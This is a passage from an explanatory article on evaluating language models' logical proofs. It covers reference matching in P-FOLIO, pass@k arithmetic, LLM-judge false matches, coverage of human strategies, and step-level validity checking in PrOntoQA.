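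GPT-5.2 made only two errors on the clear pairs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a language model as a judge. But it had a definition, a list of differences to ignore and only correct solutions to compare. P-FOLIO used GPT-4, a much older model, with an undefined "reasoning path" and a mixture of valid and faulty proofs, so GPT-5.2's results don't show how well GPT-4 did.

### Why simple distances fail

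Lee and colleagues also tested whether measures that need less computation could replace the judge. One was n-gram distance, here based on shared word pairs. Another was embedding distance, which compares lists of numbers that a model produces to represent each solution's meaning. In one example, two solutions used the same property of quadratic equations but different algebra, while a third used another method in similar notation. Both measures put the two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches.

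Part of the reason is what Lee and colleagues call shared scaffolding. Most solutions to a problem restate the conditions, set up the same quantities and present the answer in the same format, whatever approach they take. For each word in a solution, Lee and colleagues measured the share of all correct solutions to that problem that also contained it. The average for the median problem was 61.2%. On problems with above-median overlap, both distances were much worse at telling approaches apart. FOLIO proofs probably have even more scaffolding, because every proof about the LaLaurie House has to repeat terms like "creepy haunted house" and "skyscraper".

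Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Small changes like this pushed two solutions with the same approach further apart than unaltered solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole style of presentation as well made little further difference.

### One approach, two approaches, three approaches

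A measure that fails on single pairs could still be useful for comparing whole sets of solutions. Lee and colleagues tested this by using five measures to score two sets of four solutions to the same problem, where one set covered one more approach than the other. A good measure should give the more varied set a higher score, and guessing would be right half the time.

The measures did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. One of the five, which used a language model to break each solution into steps before comparing them, had the same weakness. The pattern also held with other embedding models and on harder olympiad problems.

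Some of this drop is arithmetic. Four solutions form six pairs. The number of pairs that differ in approach is zero if all four solutions use one approach, four if they are split evenly between two, five if they use three, and six if they use four. A measure based on the average distance between pairs therefore has four extra differing pairs to detect in the easy test and only one in each of the harder tests.

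GPT-5.2 also supplied the labels for this experiment, so its labeling mistakes can count as errors by the measures. These mistakes are likely to matter more in the harder tests, where one wrong label can erase the only difference between two sets. The experiment still shows that the measures can't count approaches reliably, but it probably overstates how much of the loss of accuracy is due to them.

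### Choosing a level of detail

How many solutions a problem has also depends on what counts as different. Lee and colleagues found at least three distinct approaches for 0.7% of problems in GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 33% in the MATH training set and 49% in OlympiadBench (a harder set). They probably missed some, because GPT-5.2 suggested only four approaches per problem and each had to lead a small model to the right answer. HOLogicBench, which counts individual reasoning paths, averages 192 per problem. The problems are different, but much of the gap must come from counting paths instead of approaches.

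The same thing happens with a single pair of proofs. The table compares the short proof of the LaLaurie House problem with P-FOLIO's reference proof under four definitions of "the same."

| What has to agree | Are they the same proof? |
|---|---|
| Every step | No. D1 to D7 in the reference have no counterpart in the short proof. |
| The premises used | Yes. Both use all five. |
| The normal form | No with Prawitz's reductions, yes with the stronger rule for "or". |
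| The approach, as Lee and colleagues define it | Probably. Both link the same implications, but a strict judge could count starting from general laws as a different way to set up the problem. |

Each of these answers can be right, depending on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher checking whether a model copied a stored proof might compare every step, while one checking whether the two proofs share an idea would compare their approaches. Nikolaou recommends reporting the level at which two proofs coincide and a distance at that level, instead of a single similarity score.

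An evaluation based on matching therefore has to specify which differences it ignores, such as wording, order, step size or the use of general laws, and how the judge should handle borderline cases. It also needs people to label some pairs under the same rules, so readers can see how often the judge is wrong. Han and colleagues left the level of detail to GPT-4, so nobody can say whether a proof like the short one would have passed.

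## What can a match rate over k chains show?

A model's match rate depends on how often it reasons correctly and on how often it argues the way the human did. A better reasoner can therefore score lower than a worse one at any k. The judge's mistakes also matter more as k grows, because a model needs only one false match to pass a problem.

### A better reasoner with a lower score

Let v be the chance that a sampled chain is valid, and let r be the share of valid chains that take the reference's route. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that only valid chains can match. Each chain then matches with probability vr. If the chains are independent, the chance that at least one of k chains matches is

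pass@k by matching = 1 − (1 − vr)^k

and the chance that at least one is valid is

pass@k by validity = 1 − (1 − v)^k

Suppose 90% of model A's chains are valid, and 10% of those take the human's route. For model B, 30% of chains are valid, and 90% of those take the human's route.

| Chains per problem (k) | A, matching | B, matching | A, validity | B, validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% | 90% | 30% |
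| 5 | 38% | 79% | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 10 | 61% | 96% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 20 | 85% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A is three times as likely as B to write a valid proof, but B has the higher match rate at every k. More samples can't reverse the order, because it depends only on vr, which is 0.09 for A and 0.27 for B.

Sampling several chains raises A's score from 9% to 85%. That happens to be close to v, the share of A's chains that are valid (90%), but with 50 chains the score would be 99%. The match rate does not measure v at any value of k.

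In real models, v and r vary from problem to problem, which greatly affects the match rate over k chains. Suppose A always takes the human's route on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. Its average v and r are unchanged, and it still scores 9% with one chain, but with 20 chains it scores 10% instead of 85%. Repeated sampling makes up for a difference in route only if the model varies its route between attempts on the same problem.

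### How the judge's mistakes add up

Now let f be the chance that the judge answers "match" for a chain that doesn't follow the reference, and g the chance that it misses a true match. The chance of a "match" verdict on one chain is then

vr(1 − g) + (1 − vr)f

The table compares the two kinds of mistake, assuming that they are independent from chain to chain.

| Case | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
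| Model B, no mistakes | 27% | 79% | 99.8% |
| Model B, judge misses 20% of true matches | 22% | 70% | 99.2% |
| A model that never takes the human's route, f = 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |

With 20 chains, the missed matches hardly affect B's score, because B usually has other matching chains. But a model can pass a third of the problems without ever following the reference, because one false match among the 20 chains is enough to pass.

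Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe the same asymmetry for code. More samples can make up for a wrong rejection, but they can't make a test less likely to accept a broken program. In proof grading, more samples can't make up for wrong rejections if all of a model's valid chains take a different route from the human proof, because even an accurate judge will reject them at any k.

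Nobody has published f for P-FOLIO's judge, but a few percent is plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for the similar task of deciding whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 was right on 87.1% of the pairs that were the same and 96.8% of those that were different, so g was 12.9% and f was 3.2%. If f is 3.2%, a model that never took the human's route would score 48% at k = 20.

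A judge with these error rates can also make some scores too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's mistakes raise low rates and lower high ones. The two effects cancel when the true rate is f/(f + g), which is 20% for the judge of criticisms. With one chain per problem, such a judge would understate the match rate on problems where the model usually takes the human's route and overstate it where the model rarely does. Taking the best of 20 chains removes most of the understatement but magnifies the overstatement.

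All these figures for k = 20 assume independent mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) splits a language model judge's error on an answer into a systematic part, the average over repeated runs, and a fluctuation around that average. If f is 2% only because the judge always accepts the model's usual chain on 2% of the problems, false matches add 2 points at every k. At the other extreme, if no problem gets more than one false match, they add 40 points at k = 20.

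### Two explanations for GPT-4's rising score

A simple model comes close to P-FOLIO's scores for GPT-4. Suppose 55% of the problems match on every attempt, and each chain for the other 45% has a 1.5% chance of a "match" verdict:

pass@k = 0.55 + 0.45 × (1 − 0.985^k)

The same formula works for GPT-3.5 if 49% of the problems always match and the chance for the rest is 0.8%.

| k | GPT-4, published | GPT-4, fitted | GPT-3.5, published | GPT-3.5, fitted |
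|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.3% | 55.7% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 58.3% | 51.6% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 61.3% | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| 20 | 66.9% | 66.7% | 55.7% | 56.6% |

All the fitted values are within a percentage point of the published ones. But the formula doesn't show whether the 1.5% consists of true matches or false ones.

GPT-4 may occasionally have found the human's route on problems where it usually failed or argued differently. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found similarly rare successes, on problems where 1% or fewer of a model's samples were correct. But a judge with an f of 1.5% would produce the same curve even if GPT-4 never took the human's route. A mixture of true and false matches would fit equally well, so we can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

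If the judge had the same false-match rate f for both models, GPT-3.5's scores would limit f to at most about 0.8%. False matches would then explain at most a little over half of GPT-4's gain from 19 extra chains, and true matches would explain the rest.

But f may have differed between the models, especially since GPT-4 was judging its own chains. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports large differences of this kind for two language models judging answers to biology questions. It measures each judge by Youden's J, which is 1 − f − g and equals 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. If GPT-4 was more lenient towards its own chains, false matches could still explain its whole gain.

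The fit is also weak evidence about whether the judge makes systematic mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepted GPT-4's chain every time on some problems, those problems are among the 55% that seem to match on every attempt.

### What one match, or none, shows

A true match shows that the model can produce the human's route, but not that it does so readily. If each chain had only a 0.26% chance of matching, about one in every 20 sets of 20 chains would still contain a match. A match also doesn't show that the model worked out the proof itself, since the human proof may have been in its training data.

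If none of 20 chains matches, the model may still take the human's route fairly often. If each chain matches with probability p, all 20 fail to match with probability (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 14%. For n chains with no matches, the bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 15% for 20 chains and 1% for 300.

The bound assumes that the chains are independent and that the judge misses no true matches. If P-FOLIO's chains were nearly identical because of the temperature setting, 20 of them gave little more information than one would have. Without a validity check, a problem with no match is compatible with any value of v, since the model may have written 20 faulty proofs or 20 valid ones.

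### When the human's route is the right target

Sometimes researchers want to know whether a model takes a particular route. A tutoring program, for example, may need to explain a proof using only the rules a class has learned. P-FOLIO's references would suit a class that hasn't covered proof by cases or contradiction. But a student usually sees one explanation, so the match rate for a single chain is more relevant than the rate for the best of 20, unless a teacher picks from several.

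Researchers may also want to know whether a model has learned to imitate an expert's method. For that they need r, the share of valid chains that take the expert's route. B is the better imitator, with an r of 90% against A's 10%, even though it's the worse reasoner. To estimate r, researchers have to count valid chains as well as matches. Han and colleagues could have used r to test whether the human proofs in GPT-4's prompt changed its reasoning or only its style, which they couldn't tell from their ROUGE scores.

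Matching is also the natural way to test whether a model can recall a known proof, and research on memorized text already uses the same arithmetic. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave a model the first part of a passage from its training data and calculated the chance that it would continue the passage word for word. In one example, the model failed to reproduce the passage when it always output the most likely next token, because one token of the original ranked second. With random sampling, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage on each attempt, so 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

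Hayes and colleagues could calculate this chance directly from the model's token probabilities, without drawing many samples. That isn't practical for a proof route, because countless differently worded proofs can take the same route.

Even an exact match doesn't prove recall, since a model can sometimes predict text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar ones from after its training cutoff. Given the first 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and an estimated 1.84% of passages it couldn't have seen. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

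Short proofs probably have the same problem. If a proof needs only two or three steps, most solvers will take the same route, so a match is weak evidence that the model remembered or imitated anything. A match on a long proof with an unusual lemma would be much better evidence.

### Controls for a match rate

Checking whether the unmatched chains are valid would separate v from r. Of 100 chains from A, 91 would fail to match, and 81 of those would be valid. Of 100 from B, 73 would fail to match, and only 3 of those would be valid. The check would show that A loses credit mostly for taking other routes and B mostly for faulty reasoning.

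To measure the judge's false matches, researchers would give it the same 20 chains with a mismatched reference, a proof that none of them follows, and count how often it still found a match. Another valid proof of the same problem, similar in style and length but taking a different route, would be a better control than a proof of an unrelated problem, which would be too easy to reject. Some chains might follow the substitute proof, and people would have to find and exclude them. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem when they used recent books as unseen text and had to remove older passages that the books quoted.

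Let R be the share of problems that pass with the real reference and b the share that pass with the mismatched one. If false matches are equally likely whether or not a problem also has a true match, the share of problems with a true match is

(R − b)/(1 − b)

For GPT-4 at k = 20, R is 66.9%. If b were 26%, the estimate would be 55%, the same as the score with one chain, and false matches could explain the whole gain. If b were close to zero, nearly all of the gain would be real.

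People could also label some of the judge's verdicts to estimate f and g. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use such labels to correct a judge's scores. If p is the share of single chains that the judge accepts, the corrected share is

(p − f)/(1 − f − g)

The labels need to come from the task itself. Correcting GPT-4's 55.3% with the error rates from the study of reviewers' criticisms would give 62%. That is more than the 58.2% of its proofs that Han and colleagues found correct, so those rates probably don't apply to P-FOLIO's judge. Fiedler also warns against using one model's labels to correct another's score, because this can reverse their ranking.

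Late matches, which appear only after several failed attempts, need the closest checking. When f is 2%, about 5% of "match" verdicts are false on a problem where 27% of chains truly match, but 66% are false on a problem where only 1% do. Problems with no early match are more likely to have a low rate of true matches, so the share of false matches should rise with each further attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in code, where models solved the easy problems within a few attempts and programs that passed later were more often wrong.

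Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) confirmed it for mathematics in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They had a model write up to eight solutions per problem and accepted those with the right final answer. Three mathematics PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group each came from. They judged 28% wrong for problems where the first accepted solution came within two attempts, 35% where it came on the third or fourth, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

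Two language models that Rao and colleagues used as checkers found far fewer errors. In the group with the latest successes, they marked 24.4% and 12.6% of the accepted solutions as wrong, so people should do this check. Even if the P-FOLIO test covered all 1,430 problems, GPT-4 would have produced its first match after the first attempt on only about 166 of them. Checking those would take only about 14 hours at five minutes each.

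## Do several human references solve the problem?

With several references, a grader wrongly rejects fewer valid proofs, but some valid routes are still missing from the references. In a 2026 study of competition mathematics, 9% to 18% of a model's valid strategies, depending on the model, were absent from a collection of human solutions. A reference set can be complete only for artificial puzzles, where a program can list every proof, but the format of these puzzles rules out most of the variety in proofs.

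### When a program can list every proof

The RuleTaker datasets contain short, computer-generated puzzles in simple English. In one puzzle, the facts are that Charlie is blue and big. The rules include that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. To prove that Charlie is quiet, a solver goes from blue to kind to young, then combines "young" with "big". If the puzzle also included the fact that Charlie is young, there would be a second, shorter proof.

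*PRover* (2020) answers such a question and predicts one proof as a graph. One part of the model selects the facts and rules, another selects the links between them, and an optimizer assembles a connected graph. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) instead had a language model write the proof as text. They gave a proof from either system full marks if its graph was identical to any proof on the list, and zero otherwise.

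| Steps of reasoning needed | PRover, proofs correct | ProofWriter, proofs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 65.1% | 86.4% |
| All questions | 87.1% | 96.2% |

Both systems gave the right answer to about 99% of the questions, so many of PRover's right answers came with faulty proofs. In the entailment-tree studies, longer problems also had lower match rates, but nobody could tell how much of the decline came from valid alternatives. Here the list of proofs is complete, so PRover's decline must come almost entirely from its own mistakes. The exception is a sound proof with an unnecessary extra fact, which would still fail an exact match.

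The list can be complete because the format allows little variation. A graph has no wording or order of writing, and each step applies exactly one rule. Rules can only be applied to facts, so a solver can't join two rules into a general law, as P-FOLIO's annotator did with "no creepy haunted house is a skyscraper". Of the five routes from "creepy" to "not a skyscraper", only the forward one would fit the format. The format also excludes proof by cases and proof by contradiction.

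Even so, some questions have over 3,000 proofs. The number grows by multiplication. If a rule has two conditions and each can be proved in ten ways, there are 100 combinations.

### Scoring a set of proofs

A model that writes one proof can pass this test without finding any of the others. *MULTIPROVER* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) therefore trains a model to produce all the proofs. The better version writes one proof, uses it as input when writing the next, and stops when it produces an empty graph. Training pairs the predicted proofs with the listed ones in whichever way gives the lowest error, so their order doesn't matter.

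Each question was scored by precision, the share of the model's proofs that are on the list, and recall, the share of the listed proofs that the model found. If the list has three proofs and the model writes two, one of which is on the list, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. The strictest score counts a question only if the answer and the entire set of proofs are right.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answer and all proofs right |
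|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover, one proof per question | 87.1% | 84.0% | 84.7% | 81.2% |
| PRover, always three proofs | 33.3% | 86.7% | 47.2% | 0% |
| multiPRover | 89.1% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 85.5% |

The middle row is relevant to pass@k. When Saha and colleagues made a version of PRover write three proofs for every question, only one of the three was correct on average. The two incorrect proofs lower precision but would not lower pass@k, which requires only one correct proof.

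About 87% of the questions have a single proof. Saha and colleagues calculate that a perfect model limited to one proof per question would have a recall of 92%. If the dataset had stored only one proof per question, picked at random, a valid proof for a question with p proofs would match it with probability 1/p. The average of 1/p over all questions equals the recall of the perfect one-proof model, so a single reference would reject 8% of that model's proofs.

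The problem gets worse with depth. Among questions that need five steps, 23.1% have more than one proof. A randomly chosen reference would reject at least half of the valid proofs for each of these questions, or 12% to 23% across all five-step questions. These figures are low for logic in general because the format excludes most alternative proofs.

### Sorting human solutions into strategies

People can collect many proofs of an ordinary mathematics problem, though nobody can list them all. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered solutions that users of the website Art of Problem Solving had posted to 80 problems from three American competitions (AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME). They sorted the solutions into 217 strategy families, an average of 2.7 per problem. Two solutions belong to the same family if they share the decisive idea, even if the algebra or the order of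 calculation differs.

One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. The human solutions form two families:

- Arrange all nine cubes and remove the last one. Every tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of nine, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260.
- Split the problem by the color of the cube left out. There are 280 towers if it is red, 420 if it is blue and 560 if it is green, again 1,260 in total.

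GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, started from all 6,561 ways to color eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of one color. The study counts this as the second family because the coding notes classify it as another form of casework, though a stricter coder could call it a third family.

Two pairs of human coders independently sorted the solutions to 30 of the problems. They agreed on 93.3% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.865, far above the value of about 0.6 for the students who compared pairs of solutions for Lee, Kim and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues first reconciled the coders' differing labels into a common list, then measured whether each coder had marked each item as present. Reconciling the labels probably removed some of the disagreement.

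### What four models found

Yang and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026. They gave each model every problem twice, asking once for a solution and once for multiple distinct strategies. Two language models compared each strategy with the human ones and judged whether it was valid, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy with one solution | Valid strategies | Human strategies found, out of 217 | Valid strategies outside the human set |
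|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 (69.1%) | 34 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 (59.9%) | 21 (14%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 (59.0%) | 24 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 (46.1%) | 10 (9%) |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. Its entries add up to 89, but some models found the same strategies, so Yang and colleagues count 50 different ones.

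A grader who accepted only the human strategies would reject all 50. One of them solves a problem about a player who starts at 0 and tosses a coin eight times, moving up one for heads and down one for tails. What is the chance of reaching 4 at some point? The website had four strategies, all of which count the successful sequences by some kind of casework or enumeration. Gemini used the reflection principle instead:

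1. Nine sequences end above 4, so they must have reached it, and 28 end exactly at 4.
2. Take any sequence that reaches 4 but ends below it, and swap heads and tails after the first visit to 4. The result ends above 4.
3. This pairs the two groups one to one, so nine sequences also reach 4 and end below it.
4. The total is 9 + 28 + 9 = 46 out of 256, or 23/128.

This is a well-known technique in probability, so a strategy can be missing from four references without being exotic.

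Thirteen of the 80 problems had only one human strategy, as in P-FOLIO. The models found 15 more valid strategies across eight of them, an average of 1.2 for each of the 13 problems, compared with about 0.5 on the other problems. Much of this difference may come from the subject rather than the number of references, because ten of the 13 problems came from combinatorics and probability, where the models found about one new strategy per problem anyway.

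The exact number of new strategies depends on close calls. In one, on a problem about choosing numbers so that no two add up to a third, the two language models disagreed about whether the strategy was new. The human verdict was that it was, although the stated reason was that it resembled an existing strategy but was more creative.

People also checked a sample of the cases where the two language models had agreed, and accepted 99.6% of the validity labels but only 84.7% of the strategy labels. The strategy labels were much less reliable even though there was a written list of strategies to compare against. Validity was probably easier to judge here than it would be for full proofs, because every problem has a known numerical answer.

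### Human strategies that the models missed

Together, the four models found 175 of the 217 human strategies and missed 42. They missed the largest share in geometry, where they found 71.7% together and Claude alone found only 30.2%. In algebra, the four models found 97.3%.

A single reference can't show how many strategies a model can produce. A model that solves every problem and always matches the stored solution gets a perfect score, whether it can produce one or six. Researchers who want to know how flexibly a model reasons therefore need several references, even if they can check validity perfectly.

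The human set has an advantage in this comparison, because many people contributed to it over years while each model had one attempt. Yang and colleagues gave the models two more attempts at 20 of the problems, which have 55 human strategies between them:

| Model | Found in one run | In two runs | In three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 36 | 38 |
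| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 27 | 30 |

Including strategies outside the human set, the total rose from 144 after one run to 167 after two and 177 after three. These totals add up the four models' separate counts, so a strategy that all four found counts four times. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains diminish. That is clear for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, but Gemini gained two human strategies in each extra run, and Claude gained more in the third run than in the second. Three runs are too few to show where any model would stop finding new strategies. After three runs Gemini, the strongest, had found 71% of the human strategies.

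The coverage figures come from models listing several strategies in one response, whereas pass@k requires independent samples. A model writing a list can avoid repeating strategies it has already given, and the prompt also told the models what counted as distinct. Twenty separate requests for one solution might produce the same strategy twenty times. The coverage figures therefore show what a model can produce when asked for variety, and its pass@k by matching could be much lower. It could also be higher, because a model asked for a concise list may stop early.

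Training data could also have raised the coverage figures. The problems and solutions are public, so the models may have seen some of the human strategies during training.

### How many references would be enough?

In the study's list, 13 problems have one human strategy, 24 have two, 24 have three, 13 have four, four have five and two have six. The table uses these counts to give a rough estimate of the average chance that a model's strategy matches a stored one. It assumes that the model solves each problem by one of its human strategies, that the dataset stores only some of these, chosen at random, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

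| References per problem | All references use different strategies | Each writer picks a strategy independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 77% | 65% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |

With a single reference, more than half of these valid solutions would fail. A second reference helps a great deal, but less if its writer hasn't seen the first, because the two may use the same strategy. The calculation assumes that all strategies are equally popular. If most people and models prefer the same one, more than 47% of valid solutions would pass with a single reference, and extra references from independent writers would add less.

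None of the columns includes strategies outside the human set, so the true rates would be lower. The problems also aren't typical, since Yang and colleagues balanced those with many posted solutions against those with few.

More references also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a match in 2% of comparisons, and its mistakes are independent. With one reference and 20 chains per problem, it would pass a model that never takes the reference's route on a third of the problems. With three references there are 60 comparisons per problem, and the share rises to 70%. This problem affects a language model comparing written proofs, but not a program that compares graphs exactly. Adding references to P-FOLIO's test could therefore raise scores through false matches as well as through correct matches to other routes.

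### References as a guide for the grader

References can also help a grader without serving as the standard. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, collected human solutions to olympiad problems from the same website and used them to award partial credit. Their grader is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which works in five steps:

1. It reduces each human solution to between two and five main ideas, and groups the solutions that have the same ideas in the same order.
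2. It does the same for the proof to be graded and finds the closest group. The measure is how many main ideas agree from the start, with ties broken by how many agree in the same order overall.
3. It breaks a solution from that group into main steps and smaller ones.
4. It writes a marking scheme that divides seven points among the main steps.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and awards points.

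Under the instructions, a proof that takes a different route from the reference can still get full marks if it achieves the same kind of insight, doesn't contradict the reference and is complete. But an incomplete step on a different route gets no credit, even if its main idea is right, while an incomplete step on the reference's route can get some.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the grader on two sets of model-written proofs that people had already graded. One has 90 proofs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for problems on the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The other draws on 385 solutions by twelve models from MathArena, a website that tests models on competitions. The researchers left out most of the solutions that had scored zero because there were so many.

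| Grader | MathArena: average error in points | MathArena: within one point | Shortlist: average error in points | Shortlist: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request, no reference | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| Closest reference, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| All five steps, points for milestones | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |

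In the last version, a proof earns points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference, or equivalent ones.

The improvement is large, partly because the simple grader did so poorly. On MathArena, always guessing the most common grade would have come within one point 56% of the time, far more often than the simple grader did. Averaging several of the simple grader's attempts didn't consistently help, so more computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

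On MathArena, adding the closest reference reduced the average error by only 0.05 points, while then adding the analysis and the marking scheme reduced it by another 0.78. The reference still matters because the marking scheme depends on it, but mainly for deciding how much each part of a proof is worth.

Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test the five-step grader with one fixed reference per problem, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from having several references to choose from. They also found that even the simple grader was good at separating complete proofs from incomplete ones. Its errors came mostly from giving too much credit for partial progress. Pass@k needs only a yes-or-no grade for each proof, so references may add much less there than the table suggests.

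### What more references would cost

Both teams could use solutions that people had already posted for free. Even so, Yang and colleagues stopped at 80 problems because sorting the solutions took so much expert work. FOLIO's problems have no such archive of solutions, so somebody would have to write every additional proof.

At the average writing times that Han and colleagues report, a second proof for every problem would take roughly 460 hours, divided as follows:

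| Human proofs | Number | Time for one more reference each |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five steps | about 1,060 | about 90 hours |
| More than five steps | about 370 | about 370 hours |

The longer proofs are about a quarter of the total but would take four fifths of the time. They also need extra references most, because the number of possible routes grows quickly with length. A second reference for only the short proofs would be quick to write, but many short problems have few real alternatives. The time estimates leave out checking, and the errors in the existing proofs suggest that new ones would need to be checked carefully.

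Extra references can cover different strategies but not every sequence of steps. A chain of ten implications has 16,796 step-by-step routes, and writing them all out at an hour each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A judge would still have to recognize small variations as the same proof.

New annotators would also need different instructions. P-FOLIO's rules don't allow proof by cases or by contradiction, so even if ten annotators each proved the same problem, a model that used either method could match none of them. Lifting those two restrictions and asking each new annotator for a route unlike the existing ones would probably gain more than asking for another proof.

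Models are a cheaper source of references. Researchers could examine the model proofs that match no reference and add the valid ones to the set, which is in effect how Yang and colleagues found their 50 new strategies. But they would have to check whether each proof is valid before adding it, and they would then no longer need a match to grade it.

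## Can a chain's validity be judged directly?

A program can check a chain with near certainty if the model writes it in a language the program can parse. If the chain is in ordinary prose, something has to interpret it first. Language models now do this well enough to be useful, but they still pass many faulty proofs. In a 2026 study of university mathematics, one of the best model graders passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed.

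### Checking each sentence by program

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, made formal checking possible by keeping the language very simple. Their program generates the questions in their dataset, PrOntoQA, from a few categories and the links between them. One question includes the premises "Each cat is a carnivore", "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", "Carnivores are mammals" and "Fae is a cat", and asks whether Fae is not herbivorous. In many questions the categories have invented names such as "wumpus", so a model can't rely on facts about cats from its training data.

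The same small grammar produces every sentence, so a parser can turn each one back into a logical formula. Each question came after eight worked examples, and the models mostly followed the style of those examples. A sentence that the parser can't process counts as wrong.

The checker goes through the model's chain in order and keeps a list of the statements proved so far. It treats each new sentence as follows:

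- A premise, or a statement already on the list, passes at once.
- For a statement about an individual, such as "Fae is a carnivore", the checker looks for a rule with that result, such as "cats are carnivores". It then tries to prove "Fae is a cat" in the same way, and so on back to the premises.
- For a general rule, such as "cats are mammals", it looks for a series of premises that leads from cats to mammals.
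- If none of this works, the sentence is invalid.

The chain passes if the right conclusion is on the list at the end. The reference supplies that conclusion but does not affect which routes count as valid.

Saparov and He also label each step. The examples in this table assume that the model has already written "Fae is a cat".

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid, atomic | Follows by one use of modus ponens, which infers B from "if A then B" and A | Fae is a carnivore |
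| Strictly valid, non-atomic | Follows by several uses of modus ponens, with steps left out | Fae is a mammal |
| Broadly valid | Needs another rule, which joins two general laws into one | Every cat is a mammal |
| Invalid | Doesn't follow | Every carnivore is a cat |

Another label, "misleading", does depend on the reference proof. It applies to a step whose premises are in that proof but whose conclusion isn't. For example, if the model has to show that Fae is not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" is misleading because it's true but doesn't help.

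The label makes sense for PrOntoQA, where each question has only one proof. Elsewhere it could penalize a good step. In the short proof of the LaLaurie House problem, line (d) is the conclusion that the house is not in an urban area, which follows from premise 1 and the fact that the house is a mansion. P-FOLIO's reference proof contains both but not (d), so (d) would count as misleading even though the short proof needs it.

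### How large can a step be?

The most lenient version of Saparov and He's test lets a model skip any number of steps. A chain consisting only of "Fae is not herbivorous" would pass, because the checker can find the missing steps. A more powerful prover makes this problem worse because it can fill in larger gaps.

This weakens one of Saparov and He's conclusions. They found that the lenient test agreed best with the share of right answers, and took this as a sign that it was the best measure of reasoning. But the test itself produces some of that agreement, because a correct conclusion stated without its supporting steps passes and usually comes with the right answer. The effect was probably small here, because only 2.4% of the steps in the five-step problems with invented names were non-atomic.

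A chain can also pass with an invalid sentence in it, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on that sentence. The same chain fails under the stricter definition of validity, which requires every step to follow.

Another choice is whether a step must follow from the lines it cites or can follow from any available lines. For example, the faulty chain's first step, "By premise 5 the house is a creepy haunted house", follows from premises 4 and 5 together but not from premise 5 alone. A checker that uses all the premises would accept the step, while one that uses only the cited premise would reject it. This choice decided the verdict on many of the steps that Ansari and Liza checked in P-FOLIO's human proofs.

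Checking steps one by one isn't enough either. Saparov and He tested several OpenAI models from 2022, and only the largest, InstructGPT, did better than chance. In its five-step problems with invented names, about 93% of the steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. Yet in its failed proofs, the first departure from the reference proof was most often a valid but misleading step. The model then kept reasoning correctly for a while but never reached the conclusion. A validity check therefore also has to confirm that the chain reaches the conclusion.

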